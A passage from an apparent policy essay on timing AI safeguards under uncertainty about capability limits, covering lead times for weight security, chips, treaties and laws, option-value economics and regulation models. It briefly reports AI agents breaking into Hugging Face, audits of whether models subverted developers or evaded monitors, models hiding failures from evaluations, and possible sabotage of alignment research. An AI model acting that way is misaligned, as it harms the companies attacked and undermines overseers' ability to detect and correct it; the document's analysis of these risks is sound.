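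One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. If they started when OpenAI signed the contract, their work would end in March 2027, eight months after the Hugging Face attack. If the recent pace continued, AI would by then complete tasks more than four times as long as in July. The findings could still improve OpenAI's safeguards, but any findings about particular models would describe systems already well behind the best.

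The year's events give some support to both sides of the alarm debate. Yudkowsky feared that people would stay silent to avoid looking foolish, but the heads of leading AI companies called publicly for slower development. OpenAI also acted partly because a model might cross a threshold the company had set in advance, much as Grace suggested. The public statements made concern respectable, but they did not settle what anyone should do. The action that followed was mostly temporary or voluntary, and in November Amodei was still asking for a law that would bind every company.

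### Present danger and the limit on capability

The incidents are strong evidence that current AI can cause harm its developers did not intend, but they provide very little evidence about how capable AI can become. Agents as capable as those of July 2026 could break into a company whether the ceiling on AI capability is low or high, so the attack, like the plateau in chess, barely changes the planner's probability that the ceiling is high.

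The 2026 evidence is enough to decide whether to contain and monitor today's models. If the value of a long pause or an international verification system depends on what later models can do, that evidence doesn't settle the case for either, though present danger can also matter to those decisions.

The worked example assumed no harm in the low-ceiling world. Suppose AI close to today's level does 15 units of harm there, and the safeguard prevents 70% of it, the same share as in the high-ceiling world. Building the safeguard in the low-ceiling world then wastes less, so the value of perfect information falls from 12 units to 5.7. If the harm in that world is above about 29 units, the safeguard prevents more than the 20 units it costs. The planner should then build it in either world, so learning the ceiling has no value.

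Evidence of present danger can therefore be enough to decide on a safeguard while the limits of AI capability are still unknown, but only if the safeguard would reduce the danger people have observed. Better isolation of agents would have reduced the risk of the July attack, whereas a treaty limiting the size of training runs might not have reduced it at all.

### Whether the evidence will come in time

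Someone who expects the evidence to come in time can point to 2026. The agents did alarming things while people could still stop them, and OpenAI changed its plans within weeks. It also fixed flaws it had not known about, some of which agents found. If each generation is only somewhat more capable than the last, the next failures will be larger but still survivable, and companies can respond each time. This argument depends on AI failing visibly long enough before it can do permanent harm for people to respond. It also depends on AI not learning to hide its failures, which is why rising evaluation awareness is a bad sign.

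The opposing case does not require a sudden leap in AI capability. After the clearest warnings so far, the quick measures took weeks, outside assessment took four months to arrange, and the main wider agreement was voluntary. None of these can replace a verification system that takes six years to set up. If governments start building that system only after they have indisputable evidence, that evidence must arrive at least six years before the point of no return. Christiano's economic test could give a few years' warning at best, and automated research might reduce that to months. This case depends on governments refusing to start slow measures while the evidence is disputed, and on those measures being necessary.

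Both cases can be right, but about different safeguards. Companies can probably get enough evidence in time to pause a training run or repair a containment system, if they keep looking for it and their tests keep working. A verification system would require clear evidence roughly six years in advance, and no sign proposed so far gives close to that much warning.

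## Safety measures that take years to build

The earlier examples used six years as an illustrative lead time for a verification system. Actual lead times for safeguards range from days to most of a decade, and they largely determine which safeguards can wait for better evidence about the limits of AI capability.

A pause in training by a single company is the quickest safety measure to start. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026 began within days of the incident that prompted it. The company did not need anyone else's consent or have to build anything first.

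### Protecting model weights against states

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) drew on interviews with 32 experts to define five levels of security for AI companies. It warned that if AI improved quickly, adequate protection would require investment "starting today". The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), should give a company a plausible chance of stopping the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion.

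Companies were far from this level of security in 2025. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated that most were at around level 2 or 3. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, also in 2025, wrote that the United States was "still years away" from being able to protect its AI systems against hostile states. Nevo, who also worked on the RAND report, wants the government to begin with a feasibility study and then build small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train them. Full-scale secure data centres, costing tens of billions of dollars, would come last.

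Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025 and wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. That implies a lead time of three to nearly five years. Most of that time is for preparation, after which the task force wants a company to be able to move to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

Buildings, chips and staffing take the longest. Rooms that hold the weights need an unbroken barrier in the walls, floor and ceiling, and builders should plan from the start to shield them against stray radio signals. Staff need vetting and continuous monitoring. Some parts of the standard may be impossible on any schedule. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned. The 2028 or 2029 date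 is therefore a target rather than a forecast, and the standard is still a first draft.

### Chips, treaties and auditors

Security features in AI chips also "require years to develop", according to Thiergart and colleagues, and a company that wants them has to ask the chipmaker before the design is final. For example, a chip should be able to block its host computer from accessing its memory, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor for this. A finished feature protects only new chips, and the old ones stay in use.

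Companies can sometimes avoid waiting years for a safety measure. For example, attackers might combine several permitted operations to extract data, and current chips can't prevent this. Instead of waiting for new chips, a company could run only programs it has checked in combination, although this would complicate its own work.

Thiergart and colleagues want chips that can prove to a distant party which software they are running. International inspectors could use a similar feature to check what a data centre is doing, but a treaty that relied on it could not work fully until chips with the feature were widespread.

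Treaties also take years. Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade before signing it in January 1993, and it entered into force in April 1997. By that standard, six years for an AI verification system would be fast. The treaty banning nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 and has never entered into force, although most of its monitoring stations are running. Governments can therefore build the technical part of a verification system before they agree on a treaty, but they may never agree on one.

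The supply of auditors is another limit. OpenAI took four months after the Hugging Face attack to sign contracts with four outside assessors, all of which already had staff. Building new expertise takes much longer. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of "AI governance", and Ord didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Illinois will require audits from 2028, which leaves little more than a year to find people who can do them.

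### How long laws take

Laws are the cases with the clearest dates, because anyone can look up when legislators first proposed a duty and when it takes effect. New York's RAISE Act, which covers the developers of the most advanced models, is a quick example, and the European Union's AI Act is a slow one. The EU act's duties for "high-risk" systems cover uses such as hiring, as well as AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

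| Duties | First proposed | Take effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 | 80 months |
| EU duties for AI in regulated products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 88 months |

The two European dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU postponed them by 16 and 12 months after passing the law, so even a fixed legal date is an unreliable guide to when a safeguard will exist. The first duties will also apply to very different technology from what existed when the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021. In 2022, a leading model could complete tasks that take a person about 30 seconds. By September 2026, a leading model could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

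### The latest-start rule

A planner who wants to wait for a signal needs time to recognise it as well as time to build. The last safe date to begin waiting is

latest start = expected deadline − lead time − recognition delay − margin for error

The deadline is the point of no return. A planner who builds without waiting can leave out the recognition delay.

Suppose a safeguard takes 24 months to build, and the planner would cancel it if AI capability were levelling off. Suppose also that it takes 13 months to find out, which is how long an S-curve with a four-month doubling time takes to rise from a tenth of its ceiling to its midpoint. If the planner waits to find out and sees no plateau, the safeguard will be ready in 37 months, in January 2030. If work starts today, it will be ready in December 2028.

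Waiting saves money if the plateau turns out to be real. Otherwise, the planner has 13 fewer months before the deadline, and the safety measures still take just as long to build.

### The example of London's flood defences

The rule comes from adaptive planning, in which planners prepare several courses of action and choose between them as conditions become clearer. *Evidence to support an adaptive approach to flood and coastal risk management*, a British government report, describes how planners tie each action to a threshold and monitor for it. Its leading example is the Thames Estuary 2100 plan for protecting London from tidal floods.

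Engineers designed the Thames Barrier to last 60 years, using climate assumptions from the early 1970s. GIZ's *Climate Change Adaptation and Risk Management Case Studies* (2024) reports that a major change to the defences would take an estimated 20 to 30 years. Work on a new plan began in 2003 because the climate projections were uncertain and the lead time was long. A conference paper on the plan, *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, puts an option on a timeline and marks the lead time for each decision point.

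The government has seven options for managing Thames flood risk at the end of the century, including improving the present Thames Barrier and building a new one, according to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. It must choose one by 2040, 30 years before the 2070 deadline for having it working, according to the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The agency has ruled out none of the options because their costs and benefits are now similar, and it will reassess them by 2030.

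Here the rule is a reason to wait, since a choice made today would probably be worse than one made in 2040. But the Environment Agency moved the deadline for choosing from 2050 to 2040 to leave enough time for planning and approval, which increased the time it allows for the work from 20 years to 30. Its *Thames Estuary 2100 Adaptation Pathway Project* adds that upgrading the tidal defences will take significantly longer than planners thought, and that some need raising earlier.

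The agency found its mistake with 27 years to spare. An AI planner may not have that much time, so the plan needs a margin for error from the start. If a 24-month build overran by half, as the Thames allowance did, it would take 36 months, which suggests a margin of 12 months. The table applies the rule with that margin and a recognition delay of 13 months.

| Time until the deadline | Latest date to start building | Latest date to begin waiting for the signal |
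|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Today | 13 months ago |
| 5 years | In 24 months | In 11 months |
| 8 years | In 60 months | In 47 months |
| 12 years | In 108 months | In 95 months |

Which row applies is very uncertain. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a median date of 2038, about 12 years away, for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, but his 80% range runs from 3 years to 100. A planner who works to the median date accepts an even chance of being late. One who will accept only a 10% chance has to use the three-year row and start today. The deadline may be even earlier, because the point of no return can come before the AI that Ord is forecasting.

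London's planners also have evidence that is much easier to interpret. They can measure the sea level and count how often the barrier closes, and neither is likely to change tenfold in a year.

### Work that later money cannot speed up

A planner who starts late might hope to catch up by spending more. How far this works depends on how much of the job has to happen in sequence. If *s* months of work must happen one after another, and *n* teams can divide another *p* months evenly between them, the job takes

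time = *s* + *p*/*n*

If *s* and *p* are both 12 in a 24-month job, ten teams would finish it in just over 13 months, and no number of teams could finish it in less than 12.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord used the term *serial depth* for the part of a project that has to be done in sequence. Builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next, and deep research may have similar stages. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, could be like this if each theory has to survive experiments before anyone can build on it. Ord was unsure how early such work needs to start, but the examples he knew from business suggested a couple of years at most.

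Ord thought most specific research should wait, because people are "nearsighted" about distant threats. Someone who spends ten years on one danger may find that another was more important, or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He thought specific research done early could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. Work that increases future capacity, such as training people or raising money, could be ten times as valuable if done early.

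Ord gave that advice expecting most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away, and cited surveys that put human-level AI in 2040 or 2050. With a median estimate of 12 years, people see the danger more clearly, and investments in future capacity have less time to grow. Both changes favour more direct work now.

Money becomes much less useful as the deadline approaches. Forethought considers a scenario in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 and doubts that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on safety before then, because there would be too little time to train researchers and start projects. Money is also of limited use for treaties, since a rich government can hire more negotiators but can't make another country's parliament ratify the result.

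### Research for early and late scenarios

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to work on scenarios where AI arrives soon, even if they are unlikely. Only people working now can prepare for those scenarios, whereas many more will have time to prepare for AI that arrives late. Extra work usually achieves less as more people join in, so a year of research should achieve more if it is spent on the early scenarios.

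He compared *S*, in which human-level AI arrives within 20 years, with *L*, in which it arrives in the 50 years after that. If the chance of solving a problem rises with the logarithm of the total work done on it, the relative value of extra work is

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of each scenario, n measures how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total work people will have done by the time they need a solution. Cotton-Barratt asked a few colleagues for estimates, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. These estimates make work on the early scenario 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3 times as valuable.

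This assumes that work today has no effect on how much people do later. His second model assumes the opposite, that each piece of work attracts more and its effect grows exponentially. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much as the early one, so the ratio is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, and work on the late scenario is about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models.

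The result depends heavily on the estimates. One colleague thought the late scenario would receive only 1.4 times as much work in total, not 10, and with that figure even the first model favours late work. But the probabilities have changed since 2015. The early scenario ends in 2035, and on Ord's current forecast the two scenarios are about equally likely. Replacing 0.22 with 1 gives ratios of 15 and 3, so both models now favour early work. The other estimates also date from 2015, and much safety research has been done since, so the finding that early work is favoured is more reliable than the exact ratios.

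### Whether AI could do the late work faster

AI labour could weaken the case for starting research early. Forethought points out that once an AI system can do a job, an employer can run as many equally skilled copies as it can pay for, without recruiting or training anyone. Copies can also think faster than people, so they could shorten sequential research, which hiring more people could not do. On this view, today's researchers are wasting effort on problems that AI will soon solve cheaply.

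How much effort people should expect to waste by starting safety work now depends on how likely AI is to help with it later. Suppose that AI will either do a hundred times as much work on a problem as people could do today, or none. If there is a 50% chance that AI will help, work done now loses about half of its expected value. If the chance is 90%, it loses about nine-tenths. Work on an important problem can easily be worth doing at half its value, and work on a few problems could be worth doing even at a tenth.

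The help may not come in time. The best systems may be available only inside the companies that build them. AI may become good at engineering well before it is good at conceptual alignment work, and in METR's November tests models were still worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Forethought accepts that if automation comes early, there may be little time to use human-level AI researchers before far more capable systems arrive. Researchers also have to be able to trust the help. Thiergart and colleagues say AI companies must guard against misaligned models sabotaging research, and a company that can't rule this out would have to check the alignment research its models produce.

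Even trustworthy AI would speed up only some kinds of work. It could design a secure building or draft a treaty in an afternoon, but constructing the building and getting governments to agree to the treaty would still take time. Physical and political work is therefore the hardest to postpone, while research done entirely on computers has the best chance of catching up after a late start.

### Which measures can wait

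A company can safely wait until late to pause training if it has already decided who can order a pause and how to stop a run. It can also delay the last six months of work to reach SL5 once the buildings, chips and staff are ready. Research tailored to one design of future AI can often wait too, because the design may change and AI may be able to help with the research.

Statutes leave less room for delay. If the deadline is at least five years away, lawmakers could wait a year or two before starting on a law that moves as quickly as New York's, but not on one as slow as the EU's.

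Work on secure sites and chip features should start now, even though some of the spending may prove unnecessary. Building them will take about as long as the time left before the earliest plausible deadlines, and current models are dangerous enough to be worth protecting whatever the limits of AI capability turn out to be. Training auditors should also start now, because every later safeguard that relies on inspection will need them.

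An international verification system leaves the least time to spare. If it took six years to build and the deadline were eight years away, governments could begin a 13-month wait at any time in the next 11 months and still meet the deadline, but only if nothing went wrong. If the work overran by half, as the Thames allowance did, it would take nine years and finish a year late even if governments started today.

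## Irreversible harm, irreversible spending and the option to wait

Governments that start building a verification system today will not get back the money and political effort they spend if AI turns out to have a low ceiling. If they start late and the ceiling is high, they may face harm that nobody can undo. Economists have studied both kinds of irreversibility since the 1970s, first for wild land and later for the climate. Irreversible harm is usually a reason to be cautious while the evidence comes in, but irreversible spending is a reason to delay the precautions.

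### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that someone who expects to learn more should be more reluctant to do something irreversible now. *Option value* is the value of keeping the choice open until they have learned more.

Suppose a government can dam a wild valley. The dam would earn 3 units in the first period and 10 in the second. If left wild, the valley is worth nothing in the first period. In the second, there is a 0.4 probability that it proves to contain something precious and is worth 20 units. Otherwise it is worth nothing. Nobody can restore the valley once it is flooded.

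If the government will never learn whether the valley is precious, it should build now, which earns 13. Building later earns 10, and never building is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8 on average. But suppose the government will find out before the second period. It can then keep the valley if it is precious and build the dam if not, so waiting is worth 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14 on average, and the government should wait. Learning raises the value of waiting by 4 units, from 10 to 14, which is more than the 3 units the dam would have earned in the first period.

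If engineers could remove the dam and restore the valley for free, the government should build at once and decide again later, which would earn 17 on average. The chance to learn more is therefore a reason to wait only because the flooding is permanent. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, like flooding the valley, whereas a company that runs a model only on its own computers can usually switch it off.

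### When the precaution is hard to undo

In *The Value of Waiting*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, applies the same reasoning to laws. He accepts that technology moves faster than government but argues that the best response is often to wait and see where problems arise. He thinks changing the rules for every innovation risks getting them wrong. His argument is stronger for a law that is hard to repeal than for one that expires after two years.

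Whether waiting is worthwhile also depends on how much of a safeguard's cost the planner can recover. In the two-world example, waiting for a perfect answer was worthwhile if the chance of being late was below 60%. If the planner could cancel a needless safeguard and recover half its cost, that threshold would fall to 30%.

Climate economists have compared the two irreversibilities. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, which favours cutting emissions before the damage is certain. But a country that closes its coal plants and builds wind farms can't get its money back if warming proves mild. Charles Kolstad modelled both in 1996 and found that the sunk spending mattered more, so the prospect of learning favoured slightly weaker cuts at first. The permanence of emissions had little effect because it matters only if bad news would make people want to undo past emissions, and in his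 model they could respond well enough by emitting less in future.

Alistair and David Ulph showed in 1997 that the prospect of learning could either raise or lower the best level of emissions today. They also showed that it lowers that level if planners would later want to remove past emissions even without learning anything new.

Irreversibility gives an AI company little reason to hold back if it can respond to bad news by withdrawing a product. The company has much more reason to hold back if the right response would be to recall copied weights or reverse an economy's dependence on AI, because it could do neither.

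### Epstein's condition

In 1980, Larry Epstein published a general condition for when the prospect of learning should make people do less now. Doing a little more today changes the best result the planner can achieve later, by an amount that depends on what the planner believes by then. If that change is less favourable on average when news has moved those beliefs than when they have stayed the same, the prospect of learning is a reason to do less today. If it is more favourable on average, the prospect of learning is a reason to do more. If the comparison comes out differently for different kinds of news, there is no general rule.

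In the valley example, a government that will learn nothing will want the dam in the second period anyway, so building it early does no harm then. A government that will learn has a 40% chance of wishing it had kept the valley, in which case it would be 10 units worse off. Building early leaves it 4 units worse off on average in the second period, so it should build less in the first period than a government that will learn nothing.

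Early safety spending can meet the same condition. In the two-world example, a planner who will learn nothing will buy the safeguard later anyway, so already owning it saves 20 units. A planner who will learn the ceiling has only a 40% chance of needing the safeguard, so already owning it saves 8 units on average. This favours waiting, but only if the safeguard would work just as well when built later. If a late safeguard would be useless, owning one early is worth 28 units on average whether or not the planner learns anything, so learning is no longer a reason to delay. Whether irreversible spending or irreversible harm matters more therefore depends largely on how long the safeguard takes to build.

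### How slowly people learned about warming

Waiting is worth less if the answer comes slowly. In 1979 a committee of American scientists estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave the same range in 2013 and narrowed it to 2.5 to 4°C in 2021.

The upper end of climate sensitivity was hard to estimate because feedbacks multiply warming. Without them, a doubling of CO₂ would cause about 1.2°C of warming. If feedbacks return a fraction *f* of any warming as further warming, the total is 1.2/(1 − *f*). Raising *f* from 0.6 to 0.7 adds one degree, but raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 adds two. Even a small uncertainty about feedbacks therefore leaves the worst case very uncertain.

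New data was also misleading for a while. In 2013 the panel lowered the bottom of its range from 2°C, the figure it gave in 2007, to 1.5°C, partly because estimates based on recent temperatures had come out low after a spell of slow surface warming. In 2021 it raised the bottom of the range to 2.5°C. Anyone who had relaxed their plans in 2013 would have been responding to something much like a false plateau.

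### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which some sectors cannot switch back, and the damage grows with the technology's power. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely one seems. Society should therefore adopt the technology in the least dangerous sectors first and extend it as confidence grows.

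In their example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster takes an average of 20 years to arrive. The damage in a sector is one to five times its output, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8% by Bayes' rule. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

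Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons to adopt a better technology more slowly. Faster growth makes a future disaster worse, and it makes a short delay matter less because so much of the benefit lies far in the future. But the delay applies mainly to the dangerous sectors. Solving their adoption rule shows that the safest sector should switch after about 9 years with the faster technology and 18 with the slower one. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

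Companies that bear only part of the damage a technology causes will adopt it too early, so Acemoglu and Lensman propose a tax set separately for each sector. If that is impractical, governments could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

These long delays depend on the model's simplifying assumption that society learns at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is reasonable because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they list learning through early adoption as a subject for future work.

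### Learning by doing

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that people discover harm only by using AI. His model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible uses that society has adopted.

The table gives the best first-period adoption under each assumption. It supposes that AI brings a benefit of 1 unit a period, that harmful AI does 4 units of damage a period, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. In the last column, time alone reveals the answer before the second period. (Some of the formulas printed in Gans's January 2024 manuscript do not follow from the payoffs he sets out, so these figures come from the payoffs.)

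| Chance that AI is harmful | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible | Learning by waiting, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full | Full |
| 20% | Full | 69% | None |
| 27% | Full | 45% | None |
| 35% | Full | None | None |

At 27%, the expected damage is slightly more than the benefit, so a planner who could learn nothing would reject AI. But if the planner can learn only by using AI, they should still adopt it in nearly half of its possible uses to find out whether it is safe. At 35%, a planner who could withdraw AI would adopt it everywhere, but one who couldn't would not adopt it at all, and so would never find out whether it was safe. A planner who can learn by waiting doesn't have this problem, because they can hold back now and adopt AI later if it turns out to be safe.

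Testing before release can provide some of the same information at less risk. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first choose between releasing an algorithm immediately and trying it in a *sandbox*, a restricted setting for experiments. After a trial, the regulator would use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the algorithm. They argue that a tax on expected harm does not work as well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each believes.

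Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues (2026), in *An Irreversible Investment Problem with a Learning-by-Doing Feature*, consider an investor who learns faster by investing more but can never withdraw the money. Under some conditions, the investor should start small and add more only when confidence in the project reaches a new high. The same could hold for safety spending, since governments would learn from a small inspection scheme how much a larger one would cost and how reliable it would be.

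Companies may not experiment at the best rate for society even if they bear all the harm. In the model in *Gradual Learning from Incremental Actions* (Laiho, Murto and Salmi, 2024), early adopters of a technology produce information for everyone else but ignore that benefit when deciding. This is a reason to expect too little adoption, whereas the harm that companies impose on others is a reason to expect too much. For AI that could cause a catastrophe, the harm to others seems likely to matter more.

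### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a company that learns both as it scales up a technology and as time passes. The company decides at each date how far to scale up, and it can never scale back. A regulator wants to influence these decisions but may know less than the company, and does not know what the company will learn.

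Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive cap. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. The company may scale up to that level and pays no tax below it. Good news lets the regulator raise the cap sooner, and bad news can stop it from rising. The cap never falls, because the company could not reverse the scaling it had already done.

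They prove that no other system of taxes and limits has a better *worst-case guarantee* than this cap. The guarantee is the lowest expected payoff to society across every way the company might learn and every set of preferences the model allows. No system can guarantee more than the regulator would achieve by running the technology itself, since the company may know nothing more than the regulator does. The difficult part of the proof shows that the cap never does worse than this. A company may stay below the cap because it has had bad news, or because it wants to keep the option of stopping at a low level in case bad news comes later. Either way, if a company so eager to expand has reason to hold back, society should want it to hold back too.

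The "worst-case" guarantee applies to an average over good and bad technologies. A regulator who follows the cap perfectly could still allow a dangerous one, so the worst disaster remains possible.

The result depends on several assumptions. The company must know at least as much as the regulator and be more willing to take risks than society, for instance because it gains more from success or suffers less from harm. Both must start with the same estimate of the probability that the technology is dangerous, and that estimate has to be reasonable. If both are too optimistic, the cap will be too high. The regulator must also be able to measure the technology's level and enforce the limit. Finally, the result assumes there is only one company. If a rival abroad faced no cap, a careful regulator could slow its own company without making the world much safer.

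If the set of technology levels is finite, the cap is the only policy that both provides this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later. This matters because companies may not take a limit seriously if they expect the government to relax it. But the proof assumes that the regulator's goals stay the same, so it doesn't apply if a new government cares less about safety.

In their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) explain why they prefer a firm limit to a tax. They warn of "weak optimism", in which each step without a disaster encourages the company just enough to take another, although society would prefer to stop. When harms are rare and extreme, a simple tax on development can lead to arbitrarily bad results, because the company may pay it and continue. A firm limit prevents this even when the company is encouraged.

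Koh and Sanguanmoo also think, with hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments was premature. In the June 2026 version of their paper, they argue that stronger systems had caused no significant harm and that scaling them up had taught people a great deal. Less than six weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack shows that a record without significant harm can give little reassurance, though it does not show that a pause in 2023 would have helped.

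### Why the ceiling is hard to learn safely

All these models of regulation concern learning whether a technology is harmful. Waiting helps less with learning how far AI can improve. If every company stopped building stronger AI models for two years, METR would have no new points for its chart, and nobody could tell whether progress was about to slow.

Even with new models to measure, a slowdown in AI progress is hard to notice until capability is about a third of the way to its ceiling. AI may still be fairly weak at that point if the ceiling is low, but if the ceiling is high, it may become dangerous long before anyone notices the slowdown.

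An observer could learn that the ceiling on AI capability isn't low without learning exactly where it is. The most direct way is to build a system that surpasses the supposed low ceiling. Whether this is safe depends on where dangerous ability begins. If it begins well above the low ceiling, developers can build a system between the two levels and learn the answer before they build a dangerous one. But if it begins below the low ceiling, the test requires building a dangerous system whether or not the ceiling is low.

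The risk of such a test affects the two-world calculation in the same way as lateness. Suppose the test would reveal the ceiling perfectly, but in the high-ceiling world it might cause the catastrophe before anyone had built the safeguard. The planner should accept the test only if the chance of this is below the limit for lateness, which was 60% with the original harms and about 4.4% with harms ten times as large.

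A pause could still produce some useful evidence. Researchers could study company records, test existing models and develop better safeguards. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the guarantee for their cap still holds when people can also use the time to make a dangerous technology safe. So a pause may be worthwhile as time to prepare, even if people learn little about the ceiling. Someone who defends a pause mainly as a way to learn the ceiling needs to explain which experiments would continue during it.

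### The people who die while the world waits

Delaying AI can also do permanent harm. About 170,000 people die every day, and highly capable AI might find cures that would save many of them. In a 2026 working paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal.

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would raise that average to about 1,400 years. If a failed launch would kill everyone at once, launching increases average life expectancy as long as the probability of failure is below 97%.

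Most of his analysis concerns how long to wait for safety research. If nobody discounts the future, the best time to launch is when the probability of catastrophe has fallen to

*P* = (*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *k*)

Here *m₀* is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m₁* is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *k* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. While the risk is above *P*, another year of research saves more expected life than that year's ordinary deaths take away. The table applies the formula to an initial risk of 50%.

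| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Launch when the risk reaches | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |

Under Bostrom's formula, launching immediately is best when safety research is very slow, because people would die waiting for little gain in safety. When research is fast, a delay of a few years is enough. He also expects research to speed up once researchers can test the dangerous system directly. He therefore favours building the system quickly and then being ready to pause before deploying it, though he does not endorse any particular policy.

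Bostrom reaches a very different answer from Acemoglu and Lensman, who find that a more valuable technology could justify a longer wait. One important reason is that the household in their model lives forever, so it can still enjoy the benefits after 60 years, when most of the people in Bostrom's model would be dead.

Many critics object that Bostrom counts only the lives of people who already exist. Most people want their children to have good lives and humanity to continue, and his main calculation gives these wishes no weight of their own. If each person alive valued humanity's survival as much as 10,000 extra years of their own life, and humanity were certain to survive without ever building superintelligence, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about 12%. Bostrom replied that he was examining one moral consideration separately, not giving his overall view. He also pointed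 out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations.

Other critics question the benefits of superintelligence. Medicine might extend lives without it, and Bostrom agrees that this would be a reason to wait longer. The people who control the technology might not share its benefits, or might use it to dominate everyone else. Bostrom's calculation treats immediate death as the worst outcome, so it leaves out futures in which people survive but suffer terribly.

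The benefits also depend on the ceiling. If AI could extend the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the acceptable risk in Bostrom's first calculation would be 33% instead of 97%. A low ceiling would probably make AI less dangerous too, so learning that the ceiling was low would reduce both the benefits lost by pausing and the need to pause.

Even someone who accepts Bostrom's argument has a reason to start some safety measures early. Bostrom thinks a pause would be most useful just before deployment, when the dangerous system exists and researchers can examine it. If rival companies had to pause together then, they would need a verification system that governments had started building years before.

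## Triggers, staged building and the dispute over how much proof to require

Governments would have to start building a verification system before anyone could prove it was needed. They might accept this more easily if they agreed in advance which observations would trigger which actions, or if they paid now for only the parts that take longest to build and decided about the rest later. Either way, they need to settle how much proof to require before imposing burdens, and AI researchers disagree sharply about that.

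### How much proof to demand

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) responds to several prominent calls for AI policy to follow evidence. In one of these calls, from 2024, seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, wanted risks to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopted highly committal policies.

Supporters of such a standard argue that a rule based on a mistaken idea of the danger can burden harmless work without reducing the real danger. They want to know the marginal risk of AI, meaning how much danger it adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. In the meantime, they want governments to improve the evidence for later rules by encouraging tests before release, collecting incident reports and protecting outside researchers from lawsuits.

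Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Researchers study the harms that are easy to measure. Unprecedented disasters leave no record beforehand. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Those successes were weak evidence of safety, since a vehicle that fails on one launch in ten has a 39% chance of nine successes in a row. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies also spent decades calling for more research to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen researchers had ties to AI or data companies that their article did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to check the article's argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

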